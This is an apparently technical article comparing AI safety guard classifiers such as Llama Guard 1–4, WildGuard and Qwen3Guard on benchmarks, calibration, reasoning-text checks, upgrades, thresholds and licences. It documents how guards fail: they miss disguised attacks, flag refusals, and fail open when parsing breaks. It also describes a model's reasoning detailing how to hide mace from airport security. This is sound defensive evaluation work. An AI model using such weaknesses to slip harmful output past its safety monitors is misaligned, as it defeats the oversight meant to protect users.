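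Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows why a guard might flag refusals. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced every answer with a blank space and had three versions of Llama Guard classify the answer. Although a blank answer cannot be harmful, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after safe prompts and only 16% after unsafe ones. The two earlier versions behaved similarly.

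The guards were therefore classifying the prompt when they should have been classifying the answer. An operator might never notice this with a compliant chat model, because an unsafe prompt usually leads to an unsafe answer and the verdict is still correct. After a switch to a more cautious model, the guard would wrongly flag many polite refusals as unsafe.

### Qwen3 and Gemma 4 in 2026

The chat models in the 2024 experiment are now obsolete. Wu and colleagues' TRACE benchmark, from August 2026, uses newer ones: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Google's Gemma-4-E4B and a copy of each that someone had modified to refuse less. All four are reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Three larger models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, labelled the reasoning and the answers by majority vote. The benchmark has 5,000 combinations of prompt, reasoning and final answer.

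Wu and colleagues then compared how well 18 guards classified text from the two Qwen models and from the two Gemma models. The table shows F1 in percent for some of the guards.

| Guard | Final answers: Qwen3 | Final answers: Gemma 4 | Reasoning: Qwen3 | Reasoning: Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 31.1 | 40.9 | 22.5 | 27.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 66.6 | 58.1 | 66.8 | 58.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 65.5 | 66.8 | 63.4 | 62.4 |
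| Llama Guard 4 | 62.9 | 63.0 | 51.0 | 50.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 62.0 | 51.2 | 62.7 | 53.1 |
| WildGuard | 69.0 | 71.5 | 55.7 | 66.8 |

The gap between the model families that wrote the final answers was less than three points for 12 of the 18 guards, including Llama Guard 3 8B, Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard. This is the best evidence so far that a guard can treat different makers' chat models alike.

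However, a guard can perform consistently across model families and still perform poorly. Llama Guard 4 misses many unsafe answers, at about the same rate for both families. Its F1 is about 62%, which is what a program that flagged every answer would score, since about 45% of all the final answers were unsafe.

ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 2 had F1 scores about 9 to 11 points higher on Qwen3's final answers than on Gemma 4's. Both guards flag a lot of harmless text, so their F1 depends heavily on how much of the text is unsafe. If the Qwen models gave more unsafe answers than the Gemma models, that alone could produce the gap. Recall and false positive rates for each family would show whether the guards work better on Qwen3's answers, but Wu and colleagues report only F1.

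WildGuard's 11-point gap on reasoning is harder to explain this way, because it runs in the opposite direction and WildGuard more often misses unsafe text than flags harmless text. Gemma 4's reasoning may really be easier for WildGuard to classify.

There is little sign that guards work better on chat models from their own family. ShieldGemma is built on Gemma 2 but did much worse on Gemma 4 than on Qwen3. All eight guards built on Qwen models scored higher on Qwen3's final answers, but by 2.7 points at most, and a larger share of unsafe answers could also explain the difference.

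### Chat models that show their reasoning

A chat model's visible reasoning can be harmful even when its answer is not. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model describes ways to conceal it in its reasoning, then refuses in its final answer. An operator who shows users the reasoning therefore has to check it as well as the answer.

To test this, the researchers gave the guards the user's prompt and the reasoning instead of the final answer. Almost equal shares of the reasoning (46%) and the final answers (45%) were unsafe, so the F1 scores are comparable.

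| Guard | Final answers | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.0% | 63.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.9% | 50.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| WildGuard | 69.9% | 59.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| Average of all 18 guards | 70.5% | 66.3% |

Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard lost 10 points or more. Their developers trained them on finished answers, which differ from reasoning. Within a few paragraphs of reasoning, a model may repeat the harmful request, list ways to fulfil it, restate its rules and change course. The guard has to classify whether any of that text would help a reader fulfil the request.

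These losses are much larger than the differences between the same guards' results on Qwen3's and Gemma 4's final answers, so for these guards the kind of text mattered more than which company's model wrote it. An operator who replaces an ordinary chat model with one that displays its reasoning should therefore treat the reasoning as a new kind of content, even if both models come from the same company. Hiding the reasoning from users avoids most of the problem.

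Length may have contributed to the worst result, the first Llama Guard's F1 of 24% on reasoning. Wu and colleagues let the chat models write up to 6,000 tokens, but Llama 2, the base of that guard, can process only 4,096 at once. Length is at most part of the reason, though, because the guard also had an F1 of only 40% on the prompts.

### Sharing a guard between chat models

The published tests leave large gaps. Neither comparison included Granite Guardian, the guard with the broadest claims. The chat models in TRACE are small enough to run on a single graphics card, but many companies use much larger closed models, whose answers may be longer and more subtle.

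WildGuard protected Tulu 2 well in the Allen Institute's simulated service, even though Tulu 2 is not one of the eight models that supplied answers for WildGuard's training data. This result is encouraging, but WildGuard was filtering prompts as well as answers, and the prompts resembled its training prompts, so the input filter may account for most of the protection.

A company with several chat models can reasonably share one input filter among them if they serve similar users under the same policy. It can share the output filter too, but should check it on a sample of each model's answers. The sample should include refusals of harmful requests, because a guard that relies too heavily on the prompt will flag them, and it should cover every language and type of content the service offers.

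If the guard's scores mean different things for different chat models, the simplest fix is to set a separate threshold for each one. Liu and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which divides the guard's raw scores by a fixed number to make its predictions less confident. They chose that number for each guard using one small dataset and applied it to several others. The average calibration error on answers fell only from 24.0 to 22.0 points for Llama Guard 3 and from 18.8 to 18.3 for WildGuard. A generic correction is therefore a poor substitute for labelled answers from the chat model the guard will check.

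## Whether newer versions classify better

In Meta's own tests, each new version of Llama Guard does better overall than the one before. Other researchers also found that Llama Guard 2 was a big improvement on the first version, but their results for version 3 are mixed, and version 4 mostly does worse than version 3 on text in their tests.

### Four guards, four tests

Meta used a different internal test for each version. The table shows the English scores it published, with a dash where it published none. Only scores in the same row are comparable.

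| Test and measure | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1's test, AUPRC | 0.945 (prompts), 0.953 (responses) | – | – | – |
| Version 2's test, AUPRC | 0.854 | 0.974 | – | – |
| Version 2's test, F1 | 0.665 | 0.915 | – | – |
| Version 3's test, AUPRC | – | 0.927 | 0.985 | – |
| Version 3's test, F1 | – | 0.877 | 0.939 | – |
| Version 4's test, F1 | – | – | about 0.53 | 0.61 |

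The F1 of 0.53 for Llama Guard 3 comes from Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4, which lists version 4's recall, false positive rate and F1, with the change in each since version 3. Version 4's F1 is 61%, a gain of 8 points, so version 3 scored about 53%.

Headline scores from different tests can't be compared directly, and the gains from each test can't be added up, because every guard that appears in two of these tests scored lower in the later one. Comparing the headline scores would suggest that Llama Guard became much worse between version 3 (0.939) and version 4 (0.61), while adding up the gains would suggest steady progress.

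### Why the same guard scores lower in a newer test

Possible reasons include that the newer test covers more categories, contains harder items, weights the categories differently or has a different share of unsafe items. The model cards support different explanations for different versions.

Meta attributes the first Llama Guard's low F1 on version 2's test to the increase from 6 categories to 11. Version 1 wrongly flagged only 2.7% of the safe items, compared with 4.0% for version 2, so its low F1 must come from missing unsafe content. This fits Meta's explanation, because version 1 had not been trained on some of the categories.

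New categories may also have hurt Llama Guard 2 in the next test, since it was not trained on Defamation or Elections. The test does not seem to have been harder in general, since Meta also ran GPT-4 on it and got an F1 of 0.805, compared with 0.796 in the previous test, and almost the same false positive rate. But unfamiliar categories should cause misses rather than false alarms, and Llama Guard 2's false positive rate rose from 4.0% to 8.1%, so something else must have changed as well.

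Version 3's score fell the most, from 0.939 to about 0.53. New categories cannot explain the drop, because Meta had trained version 3 on all 13 hazards in version 4's test. Recall and the false positive rate are more informative than the score, because neither depends on how many of the items are unsafe. Version 3's recall fell from 93% to 65%, and its false positive rate rose from 4% to 14%.

The share of unsafe items probably changed too. It can be estimated from the published figures:

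unsafe items ÷ safe items = (precision ÷ (1 − precision)) × (false positive rate ÷ recall)

For version 3's own test, this gives a ratio of 0.77, so about 43% of the items were unsafe. For version 4's test, only about 15% were. The second estimate is rough, because Meta averaged those figures over categories. If only the mix of safe and unsafe items had changed, F1 would have fallen from 0.94 to about 0.86. If only recall and the false positive rate had changed, it would have fallen to about 0.71. With both changes, it fell to 0.53.

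The only change that Meta states outright is that version 4's English score weights all 13 hazards equally, so a rare hazard that the guard handles badly affects the score as much as a common one. Llama Guard 2's results show how this can matter. Meta reports that the model missed 4% of unsafe responses about violent crimes but 28% of those about self-harm. Its recall was 82% when averaged equally over its 11 categories, whereas its overall F1 of 0.915 requires an overall recall of at least 84%.

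That difference is small compared with version 3's 28-point fall in recall, and the image guard's scores are stronger evidence that weighting is not the main cause. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* reports an F1 for each of the 13 hazards, from 0.698 for child exploitation to 0.995 for indiscriminate weapons. Their equally weighted average is 0.88, but the same guard's F1 was about 0.30 in version 4's single-image test.

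The most likely explanation for most of the fall is therefore that the test items are harder or that their labels separate safe from unsafe content differently. Meta does not describe how it chose the items in version 4's test, so this is an inference.

### What each new version gained in Meta's tests

Comparing versions on the same test is more reliable, although the newer guard has an advantage. Meta labels each test according to the newest policy, and at least some of the items in the test for version 2 came from the same sources as that version's training data.

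Version 3 improved most on version 2 in the areas for which Meta had added training data. On code, F1 rose from 0.683 to 0.885 and the false positive rate fell from 67% to 13%, so version 2 had been of little use for checking code. Results in languages other than English were less even. F1 rose from 0.681 to 0.873 in Italian but stayed level in Spanish, where the false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 2.3%. Version 2 had done well in most of these languages without being designed for them, presumably because of its base model.

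The next table compares version 4 with version 3. The older scores come from subtracting the changes that Meta reports.

| Content | Recall: v3 | Recall: v4 | False positives: v3 | False positives: v4 | F1: v3 | F1: v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 65% | 69% | 14% | 11% | 53% | 61% |
| Seven other languages | 45% | 43% | 4% | 3% | 51% | 51% |
| One image | 31% | 41% | 9% | 9% | 30% | 38% |
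| Several images | 41% | 61% | 10% | 9% | 35% | 52% |

The biggest gain is the 20-point rise in recall for prompts with several images. However, version 3 accepts only one image, so Meta gave it just the last one, and it could not detect unsafe content in the others. The result shows the benefit of supporting several images, but it is weak evidence that version 4 understands each image better. The single-image test is a fairer comparison. Recall rose by 10 points there with no increase in false positives, but version 4 still missed 59% of the unsafe responses.

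In the seven other languages, version 4 caught slightly less unsafe content than version 3 and raised slightly fewer false alarms. An operator of a text service in French or Thai would gain almost nothing from upgrading and would need to run a 12B model instead of an 8B one.

### Versions 1 to 3 on the same data

Outside researchers often run several versions on the same test, so changes in test sets don't affect the comparison. In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the first three Llama Guards on harmful requests that use technical language from finance, medicine and law. In one prompt, the user asks for ways to "obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user wants help hiding how risky some assets are.

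The researchers collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write prompts based on them. Three language models from different companies labelled the prompts and responses, and people with banking experience checked the financial ones. The final test has 2,275 items. The researchers also ran the guards on eight public benchmarks. The table shows F1 in percent.

| Test | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 8B | ShieldGemma 9B | WildGuard |
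|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist prompts | 59.3 | 75.5 | 71.1 | 17.3 | 84.4 |
| Specialist responses | 46.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 9.3 | 77.4 |
| Public prompt tests, average | 69.7 | 75.5 | 78.9 | 68.4 | 84.2 |
| Public response tests, average | 57.7 | 67.1 | 66.8 | 58.0 | 78.8 |

Llama Guard 2 beat version 1 on all four measures. The WildGuard paper had reported a similar gain on the responses in WildGuardTest, where F1 rose from 50.5% to 66.5%. Compared with version 2, version 3 did much better on specialist responses, somewhat better on public prompts, about the same on public responses and worse on specialist prompts.

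The averages also obscure cases where an older version scored higher than newer ones. On ToxicChat's real user messages, the first Llama Guard had an F1 of 61.6%, while version 2 scored 47.1% and version 3 scored 53.7%. The change to the MLCommons categories may be responsible, since they leave out some of the rude or mildly sexual content that a toxicity test is likely to include. An operator concerned mainly with that content might have been better off with the first version.

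### Version 3 against version 4

Wu and colleagues ran all four generations of Llama Guard on TRACE, including Llama Guard 4, which Choi and colleagues did not test. The table gives their F1 scores in percent, with English and Chinese shown separately.

| Text | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 39.6 | 69.3 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| English final answers | 34.2 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 64.0 |
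| Chinese prompts | 40.8 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 57.4 |
| Chinese final answers | 36.2 | 71.2 | 69.5 | 59.9 |

Version 4 scored below version 3 on all four measures. The gap was less than a point on English answers, which is too small to matter, but nearly 16 points on Chinese prompts. Meta does not officially support Chinese for either version, so the larger gap does not contradict its claim that version 4 roughly matches version 3 in supported languages.

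*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a competing guard from Alibaba, reports the same pattern. Average F1 fell from 45.6% for Llama Guard 3 to 44.1% for Llama Guard 4 on Chinese prompts, and from 62.2% to 56.5% on Chinese responses. It also fell from 46.6% to 41.7% on RTP-LX, a multilingual prompt set, and from 65.8% to 53.4% on another multilingual test. Alibaba had a reason to make Meta's guards look weak, but no obvious reason to favour one version of Llama Guard over another.

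Two groups using different data found that version 4 was worse outside English. This may be because pruning Llama 4 Scout removed some of its knowledge of other languages. Meta added training data mainly for the supported languages, so fine-tuning may not have made up for the loss in the rest. Nobody has published a test of this explanation.

The evidence for English text conflicts. Meta's test shows an 8-point gain in F1 on responses, while TRACE shows a small loss on responses and a 4-point loss on prompts. The loss on prompts may not contradict Meta's figures, which cover only responses. The safest assumption is that an operator who checks only English text will not see a large change in either direction.

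### Older guards against those from 2025 and 2026

A guard's age also matters when an operator chooses between families. GuardBench, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, was an early attempt to rank them. It combines 40 datasets, five of them new, and has a public leaderboard that opened in 2025. IBM reported that Granite Guardian models took six of the first ten places. The top four scored 85% or 86%, while the guards from NVIDIA and Meta in the top ten scored between 76% and 82%.

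Newer Granite versions did not always score higher. Version 3.1 8B came first, 3.0 8B second and the pruned 3.2 5B third, though their scores differed by a point at most. IBM's later comparison of 3.3 with 4.1 also found the newer guard slightly worse at detecting harm.

GuardBench predates the current generation of guards and does not measure speed or cost, as Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) point out in *BELLS-O*. Their benchmark covers 33 systems from 17 developers, including general-purpose models that they prompted to act as guards.

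The prompt test has 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 for each of 11 categories, and 300 harmless ones. For most categories, the researchers wrote 30% of the harmful prompts, took 40% from public datasets and generated 30% with a language model. The response test has 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless exchanges, all generated. The researchers left out borderline prompts and repeated the whole test five times. The table shows the average results for some of the guards, in percent.

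| Guard | Released | Prompts: recall | Prompts: false positives | Responses: recall | Responses: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Jun 2024 | 92.5 | 0.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Jul 2024 | 18.3 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Apr 2025 | 70.4 | 2.0 | 82.3 | 2.7 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | Aug 2025 | 93.1 | 0.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 2025 | 94.9 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 0.0 |
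| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Oct 2025 | 89.0 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 0.0 |

WildGuard, the oldest guard in the table, did about as well as Granite Guardian 3.3 and clearly better than Llama Guard 4. Newer guards were evidently not reliably better on these items.

However, the items are fairly easy because the harmful requests are unambiguous and undisguised. TRACE includes prompts rewritten with ten attack strategies, and there the newer guards have a clearer lead. WildGuard's F1 on prompts was 86.4%, close to Qwen3Guard 8B's 88.4%, but on final answers it was 69.9%, against 83.6% for Qwen3Guard. PolyGuard 8B, which was trained on WildGuard's examples and far more data, and has a newer base model, scored 84.2% on answers. An operator who uses WildGuard only to filter inputs therefore has less reason to replace it than one who also uses it to check answers.

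Size does not explain why the newer guards are better. The 0.6B version of Qwen3Guard is one-twentieth the size of Llama Guard 4, yet it caught about 93% of harmful prompts and responses in BELLS-O and beat Llama Guard 4 by almost 19 points of F1 on both prompts and final answers in TRACE. Its makers trained it on 1.19 million examples, compared with 13,997 for the first Llama Guard. Wu and colleagues suggest that more data helps, but warn that label quality and fine-tuning details could also explain the differences between guards. No release in these comparisons reliably detects harmful messages that an attacker has disguised.

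### Test items that a guard has already seen

Contamination, where a guard's training data overlaps with the test, tends to favour newer guards. WildGuard's makers could not have trained it on a benchmark that appeared a year after its release, but the makers of a 2026 guard could have used that benchmark or examples from the same source. For instance, all of TRACE's unsafe prompts come from S-Eval, a dataset that Alibaba used to train its Octopus guard, which may partly explain Octopus's high scores in TRACE.

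A new guard can also have an advantage on a test without having been trained on the exact test items. *EXPGUARD* introduces a guard that scored 93.3% on specialist prompts, compared with WildGuard's 84.4%. Its training and test sets came from the same pipeline, which used the same kinds of technical terms and the same model to write the prompts. On the public prompt tests, its lead over WildGuard was only 1.5 points.

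In Waibl and colleagues' first run, a small Mistral model finished far ahead of the others, with about 97% recall. They had generated the synthetic items with a modified Mistral model and suspected that the small model did well because it recognised the style. After a different model paraphrased those items, the small Mistral model's recall fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely moved. WildGuard is also built on a Mistral model, but this is unlikely to explain much of its recall on the prompts, because the Mistral models no longer had an unusual advantage on the synthetic prompts after the paraphrasing.

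Contamination cannot easily explain Llama Guard 4's results. It would normally help the newer version, and version 4's training data includes version 3's, so any overlap with the test data that helped version 3 should have helped version 4 too.

### Meta's objection to outside tests

Meta does not compare Llama Guard 4 with other companies' guards because, it says, they typically follow different safety policies and so cannot be compared directly. The same reasoning applies to outside tests that do not follow Meta's policy.

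The objection has some merit. ShieldGemma 9B had an F1 of 2.4% on the financial prompts in *EXPGUARD*, but Google never designed it to detect financial misconduct. In BELLS-O, two of the 11 categories, Harmful Manipulation and Integrity & Quality, have no clear equivalent in Llama Guard's list. One prompt asks how to take credit for a colleague's ideas, which is dishonest but generally not a crime. These two categories contain 200 of the 1,100 harmful prompts, and Llama Guard 4 missed about 326 prompts in total. Even if it missed all 200 because they fall outside its policy, it still missed about 126 of the other 900, or 14%. On responses, it missed about 177 of 1,000, so the two categories could account for every miss.

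Qwen3Guard shows how much a policy choice can change a guard's results. It labels content as safe, unsafe or controversial, and the operator decides whether to count controversial content as harmful. When it was counted as harmful, the 8B model caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts in BELLS-O. Counting it as safe would have lowered that figure to 82.3% from the same verdicts.

But the objection is much weaker when comparing Llama Guard 3 with Llama Guard 4. They have the same 14 categories, and the definitions in their model cards are almost identical. A test with a different policy should lower both models' scores by a similar amount, so the policy is unlikely to be the reason when version 4 scores lower on the same items. The objection is stronger for versions 1 and 2, because Meta changed the categories between them.

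How researchers run a guard can affect its results as much as the policy does. ShieldGemma 2B flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts in BELLS-O and caught only 18% of the harmful ones. In TRACE, the same model flagged a large share of harmless text. The items differ, but a reversal this large suggests that the two groups gave the guard different instructions or converted its scores into verdicts differently. Neither result reliably predicts how the guard will perform with another prompt and threshold.

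## Replacing one guard version with another in a running system

Replacing a guard with a newer version can break the service around it. The new version can need a different prompt, different loading code and more memory, and the same score can mean something different. These differences can arise even when the verdict format stays the same, as it does between Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4, which Meta calls a drop-in replacement.

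### Prompt templates

The table compares the template in Meta's documentation for the first Llama Guard with those on Meta's *Llama Guard 2* page and in its guide to version 4.

| Part of the template | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | Llama 2's | Llama 3's | Same as version 2 |
| Markers around the instructions | Llama 2's instruction tags | Same as version 1 | Headers that name the speaker, and an end-of-turn marker |
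| Messages to judge | All those from the named speaker | Only the last one | Only the last one |
| Category descriptions | What a model should not say, and what it can | Only what it should not say | Only what it should not say |
| Category codes | O1 to O6 | S1 to S11 | S1 to S14 |
| Images | None | None | Markers for each image and its tiles |

A guard that receives the wrong markers will usually still return a verdict, so the operator may not notice the mistake. Using the template packaged with each model is safer than writing the markers by hand. Meta's sample code for versions 1 to 3 does this and is almost identical for all three, so an operator who started from it mainly has to change the model's name and account for the renumbered category codes.

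The change in which messages the guard judges can matter more than the change in markers. Suppose a user asks how to poison a neighbour's dog, gets a refusal and then asks for a pasta recipe. Version 1's wording covers both messages, so the guard could return "unsafe" even after the recipe request. Later versions should return "safe" at that point. After upgrading, an operator who checks each conversation only at the end would therefore miss the question about poison, and would need to check every turn.

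Operators who customised version 1's policy also need to rewrite some of it. Version 1's descriptions list permitted content, such as arguments for and against owning firearms, but Meta's later descriptions do not.

### Reading the verdict

Granite Guardian's output format has changed more than Llama Guard's. Software for version 3.0 could read the risk from the first token. In version 3.3, the first token is part of a tag, and the verdict comes between score tags after any written reasoning. To get a probability, an operator therefore has to find the "yes" or "no" inside the score tags and read the probabilities there.

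Searching the whole output for "yes" or "no" can give the wrong verdict. In one of IBM's examples, the reasoning contains "no ambiguity" but the verdict is "yes". IBM's sample code extracts only the text between the last pair of score tags, and returns an empty value if it finds no such tags.

The operator has to decide what happens when the software cannot find a verdict. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for Llama Guard 3 treats any output without the word "unsafe" as safe, so a blank or garbled answer lets the message through. The same code connected to Granite Guardian, which answers "yes" when it finds a harm, would never block anything. Mozilla.ai's WildGuard wrapper instead blocks the message if the verdict is missing. That is safer, but a formatting error could block all traffic.

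### Software and memory

Llama Guard 3 needs version 4.43 or later of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. In the model card for Llama Guard 4, Meta tells users to install a preview build of version 4.51.3. The sample code also loads the model with different commands and requires each message to be a list of labelled parts, such as text and images, even if the message contains only text.

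Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library, which lets developers call many guards in the same way, leaves out Llama Guard 4 because it needs image-processing packages that the library does not install. The library's Llama Guard function also accepts only text, so users could not send images to the guard.

Memory can also rule out an upgrade. At the usual 16 bits per weight, Llama Guard 3 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes and Llama Guard 4 about 24, plus the memory needed to process a conversation. A 24-gigabyte card that holds version 3 would be too small for version 4 without compression. Version 4 also has fewer ready-made compressed copies. In June 2026, Hugging Face listed 15 quantised models derived from Llama Guard 3 8B and one from Llama Guard 4.

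### Resetting the threshold

Keeping the old threshold can change how many harmless messages the guard blocks. In Meta's comparison of the first two Llama Guards, both used a threshold of 0.5, but version 2 wrongly flagged about one and a half times as many safe items. An operator can choose a new threshold as follows:

1. Save a fixed sample of ordinary traffic and have people label each message as safe or unsafe.
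2. Score the whole sample with both versions.
3. Count how many safe messages the old version flags at its current threshold.
4. Find the lowest threshold at which the new version flags no more safe messages than that.
5. Read every message on which the two versions now disagree.

The following example uses invented numbers. The sample has 20 safe messages and 5 unsafe ones, and the old threshold is 0.50. The table leaves out 16 safe messages that scored below 0.50 with both versions.

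| Message | Label | Old score | New score | Old verdict at 0.50 | New verdict at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to kill a Linux process | Safe | 0.55 | 0.20 | Unsafe | Safe |
| Plot summary of a heist film | Safe | 0.30 | 0.72 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Best knife for boning fish | Safe | 0.22 | 0.64 | Safe | Safe |
| How door locks work | Safe | 0.41 | 0.58 | Safe | Safe |
| Plan for a burglary | Unsafe | 0.93 | 0.97 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
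| Phishing email | Unsafe | 0.81 | 0.90 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Where to buy a stolen passport | Unsafe | 0.58 | 0.70 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Abusive message to a colleague | Unsafe | 0.62 | 0.60 | Unsafe | Safe |
| Bomb instructions framed as fiction | Unsafe | 0.35 | 0.88 | Safe | Unsafe |

At a threshold of 0.50, the old version flags 5% of safe messages (its false positive rate), and the new version would flag 15%. Raising the new version's threshold to 0.65 brings its rate back to 5%.

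Both versions then catch four of the five unsafe messages, so they have the same recall, and their false positive rates are also the same. But they disagree on four messages. The new version catches the disguised request for bomb instructions and misses the abusive message. An operator worried about bullying might prefer a threshold of 0.59, which catches all five unsafe messages but flags two safe ones.

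A real sample has to be much larger. In August 2026, da Cruz Filho and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 8B on 600 harmless prompts, many chosen because they looked harmful. It wrongly flagged 29 of them, or 4.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.2% to 6.5%. With 5,000 safe messages, the interval around a rate of 5% would be roughly 4.4% to 5.6%.

The same researchers ran a 4-bit copy of Llama Guard 3 8B on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory and labelled 3.4 prompts per second, so 5,000 would take about 25 minutes. Labelling by hand takes much longer, so reviewers could read only the messages that at least one version scores fairly high, since most of the others will be safe. However, this would not reveal unsafe messages that both versions miss, so the sample should also include some known attacks.

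The operator should score the sample with the exact copy of the guard that will run in the service, because size and compression also affect the results. At a threshold of 0.5, the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 11.5% of da Cruz Filho and colleagues' harmless prompts, more than twice the 8B version's rate. In Meta's own tests of the 8B guard, the 16-bit original wrongly flagged 5.7% of safe English prompts and the 8-bit copy 4.5%. The 16-bit original wrongly flagged 4.0% of safe English responses, so an operator who filters both prompts and responses may want a separate threshold for each.

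Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for testing on an operator's own traffic. Mozilla.ai measured false positives for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful. WildGuard's rate was lower on XSTest (1.2% against 2.8%) but far higher on OR-Bench (79% against 13%). The OR-Bench figures match 75 and 12 out of 95 prompts, so they are imprecise, but the gap is too large to be chance. An operator replacing Llama Guard 3 with WildGuard could therefore expect fewer false alarms based on XSTest, or many more based on OR-Bench.

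### When a hosting company retires a guard

An operator who runs a guard on their own machines can choose when to replace it. Many instead pay a hosting company, which can withdraw the guard within weeks. The table shows when two hosts withdrew Llama Guard from their shared services, according to Groq's *Model Deprecation* page and Together AI's *Deprecations* page. A dash means Groq's page lists no retirement.

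| Version | Groq | Groq's suggested replacement | Together AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | – | – | 8 March 2025 |
| Llama Guard 2 | – | – | 25 February 2026 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6 June 2025 | Llama Guard 4 | 23 December 2025 |
| Llama Guard 3 11B-vision | – | – | 25 February 2026 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 5 March 2026 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 25 August 2026 |

Groq announced the end of Llama Guard 3 ten days after Llama Guard 4 came out, and gave users four weeks to switch. Nine months later it withdrew Llama Guard 4, with 23 days' notice. The second change was much harder because customers had to write a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard and new parsing code, and those who checked images needed another guard, since gpt-oss-safeguard handles only text.

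Together AI names no replacement for any Llama Guard in its list of past removals. On its *Llama Guard 2 8B* page, it only tells users to choose an alternative from its model library. The company does not offer any of the retired versions on hardware rented by the minute, though customers can ask about a monthly reservation. Other hosts may still offer some of these guards. In June 2026 Hugging Face listed Featherless AI as a host for versions 2 and 3, and NVIDIA documents version 4 in its API reference, on the page *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*.

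After Groq retires a guard model, requests for it return errors. If the operator's software lets messages through whenever a guard request fails, the chat model will keep running without a filter. If the software blocks them, the whole service may stop.

Switching automatically to a newer model would avoid the errors but could change verdicts without the operator noticing. Together AI redirects customers only when the new model is similar to the old one, and gives three days' notice. It treats a move from Llama 3 to Llama 4, or from text to images, as a new model that customers must select themselves. It recommends comparing the replacement with the current model on representative traffic, then moving traffic over gradually with a way to switch back. Switching a guard back means restoring the old template, parsing code and threshold along with the old model.

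### Why old versions stay in use

Hugging Face's download counts for June 2026 show that people still use every generation of Llama Guard. The count for version 1 comes from Meta's *LlamaGuard-7b* page.

| Version | Downloads in a month |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 15,076 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 5,880 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 61,673 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 154,991 |

These download figures do not measure the number of users, because one company's servers may download the same model many times while another company may download it once and run it for years. Researchers also download old guards as baselines, which might explain why version 1 is downloaded more than version 2.

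Staying with an older version can be practical. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 8B to label training data more than a year after version 4 came out, because their graphics card could not efficiently run models with more than 8 billion parameters. Meta still recommends Llama Guard 3 1B for phones and other small devices.

Once someone has downloaded a guard, its maker cannot update or recall that copy. The weights will not change after the operator has carefully chosen a threshold, but known weaknesses will also remain. Meta invites people to report vulnerabilities but says it will consider improvements for future versions, so a report about Llama Guard 2 will not fix the copies people are already running. Meta's licences require users to delete the model if the licence ends, but Meta has to rely on them to do so.

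### Licences

A new version can also come with new legal terms. Each Llama Guard version has the licence of its Llama generation, and someone has to accept that licence before downloading the weights. For version 4, Meta's form asks for a full legal name, date of birth and organisation. An automated installation that worked for version 3 may therefore fail until someone completes the form.

The licences differ most on whether an operator may use a guard's verdicts to train another model.

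| Guard | Licence | Training other models on its verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama 2 | Not allowed for large language models, except Llama 2 and its derivatives |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3 | Not allowed for large language models, except Llama 3 and its derivatives |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 | Allowed, but the name of a distributed model must begin with "Llama" |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 | Same as Llama 3.1 |
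| Granite Guardian, WildGuard | Apache 2.0 | No restriction |

The Llama 2 licence bars a company from using stored verdicts from the first Llama Guard to fine-tune a Mistral or Qwen replacement, and apparently even Llama Guard 4. It doesn't restrict the use of labels from the company's own reviewers. The ban covers only large language models, so it may not apply to a small classifier of another kind, though a company would want legal advice before relying on that.

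The newer terms allow projects like that of Da Cruz Filho and colleagues, who used Llama Guard 3's verdicts to train several small classifiers, including one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Anyone who distributes such a classifier has to follow the naming rule, even if it contains no Llama weights. A classifier trained on Granite Guardian's verdicts could have any name.

Apache 2.0 is also simpler for a company that sells software containing a guard. The company has to include the licence and keep the existing notices, but does not have to display "Built with Llama" or follow Meta's acceptable use policy. Replacing Llama Guard with Granite Guardian would remove Meta's two requirements, but it would require a new template, new parsing code and a new threshold.
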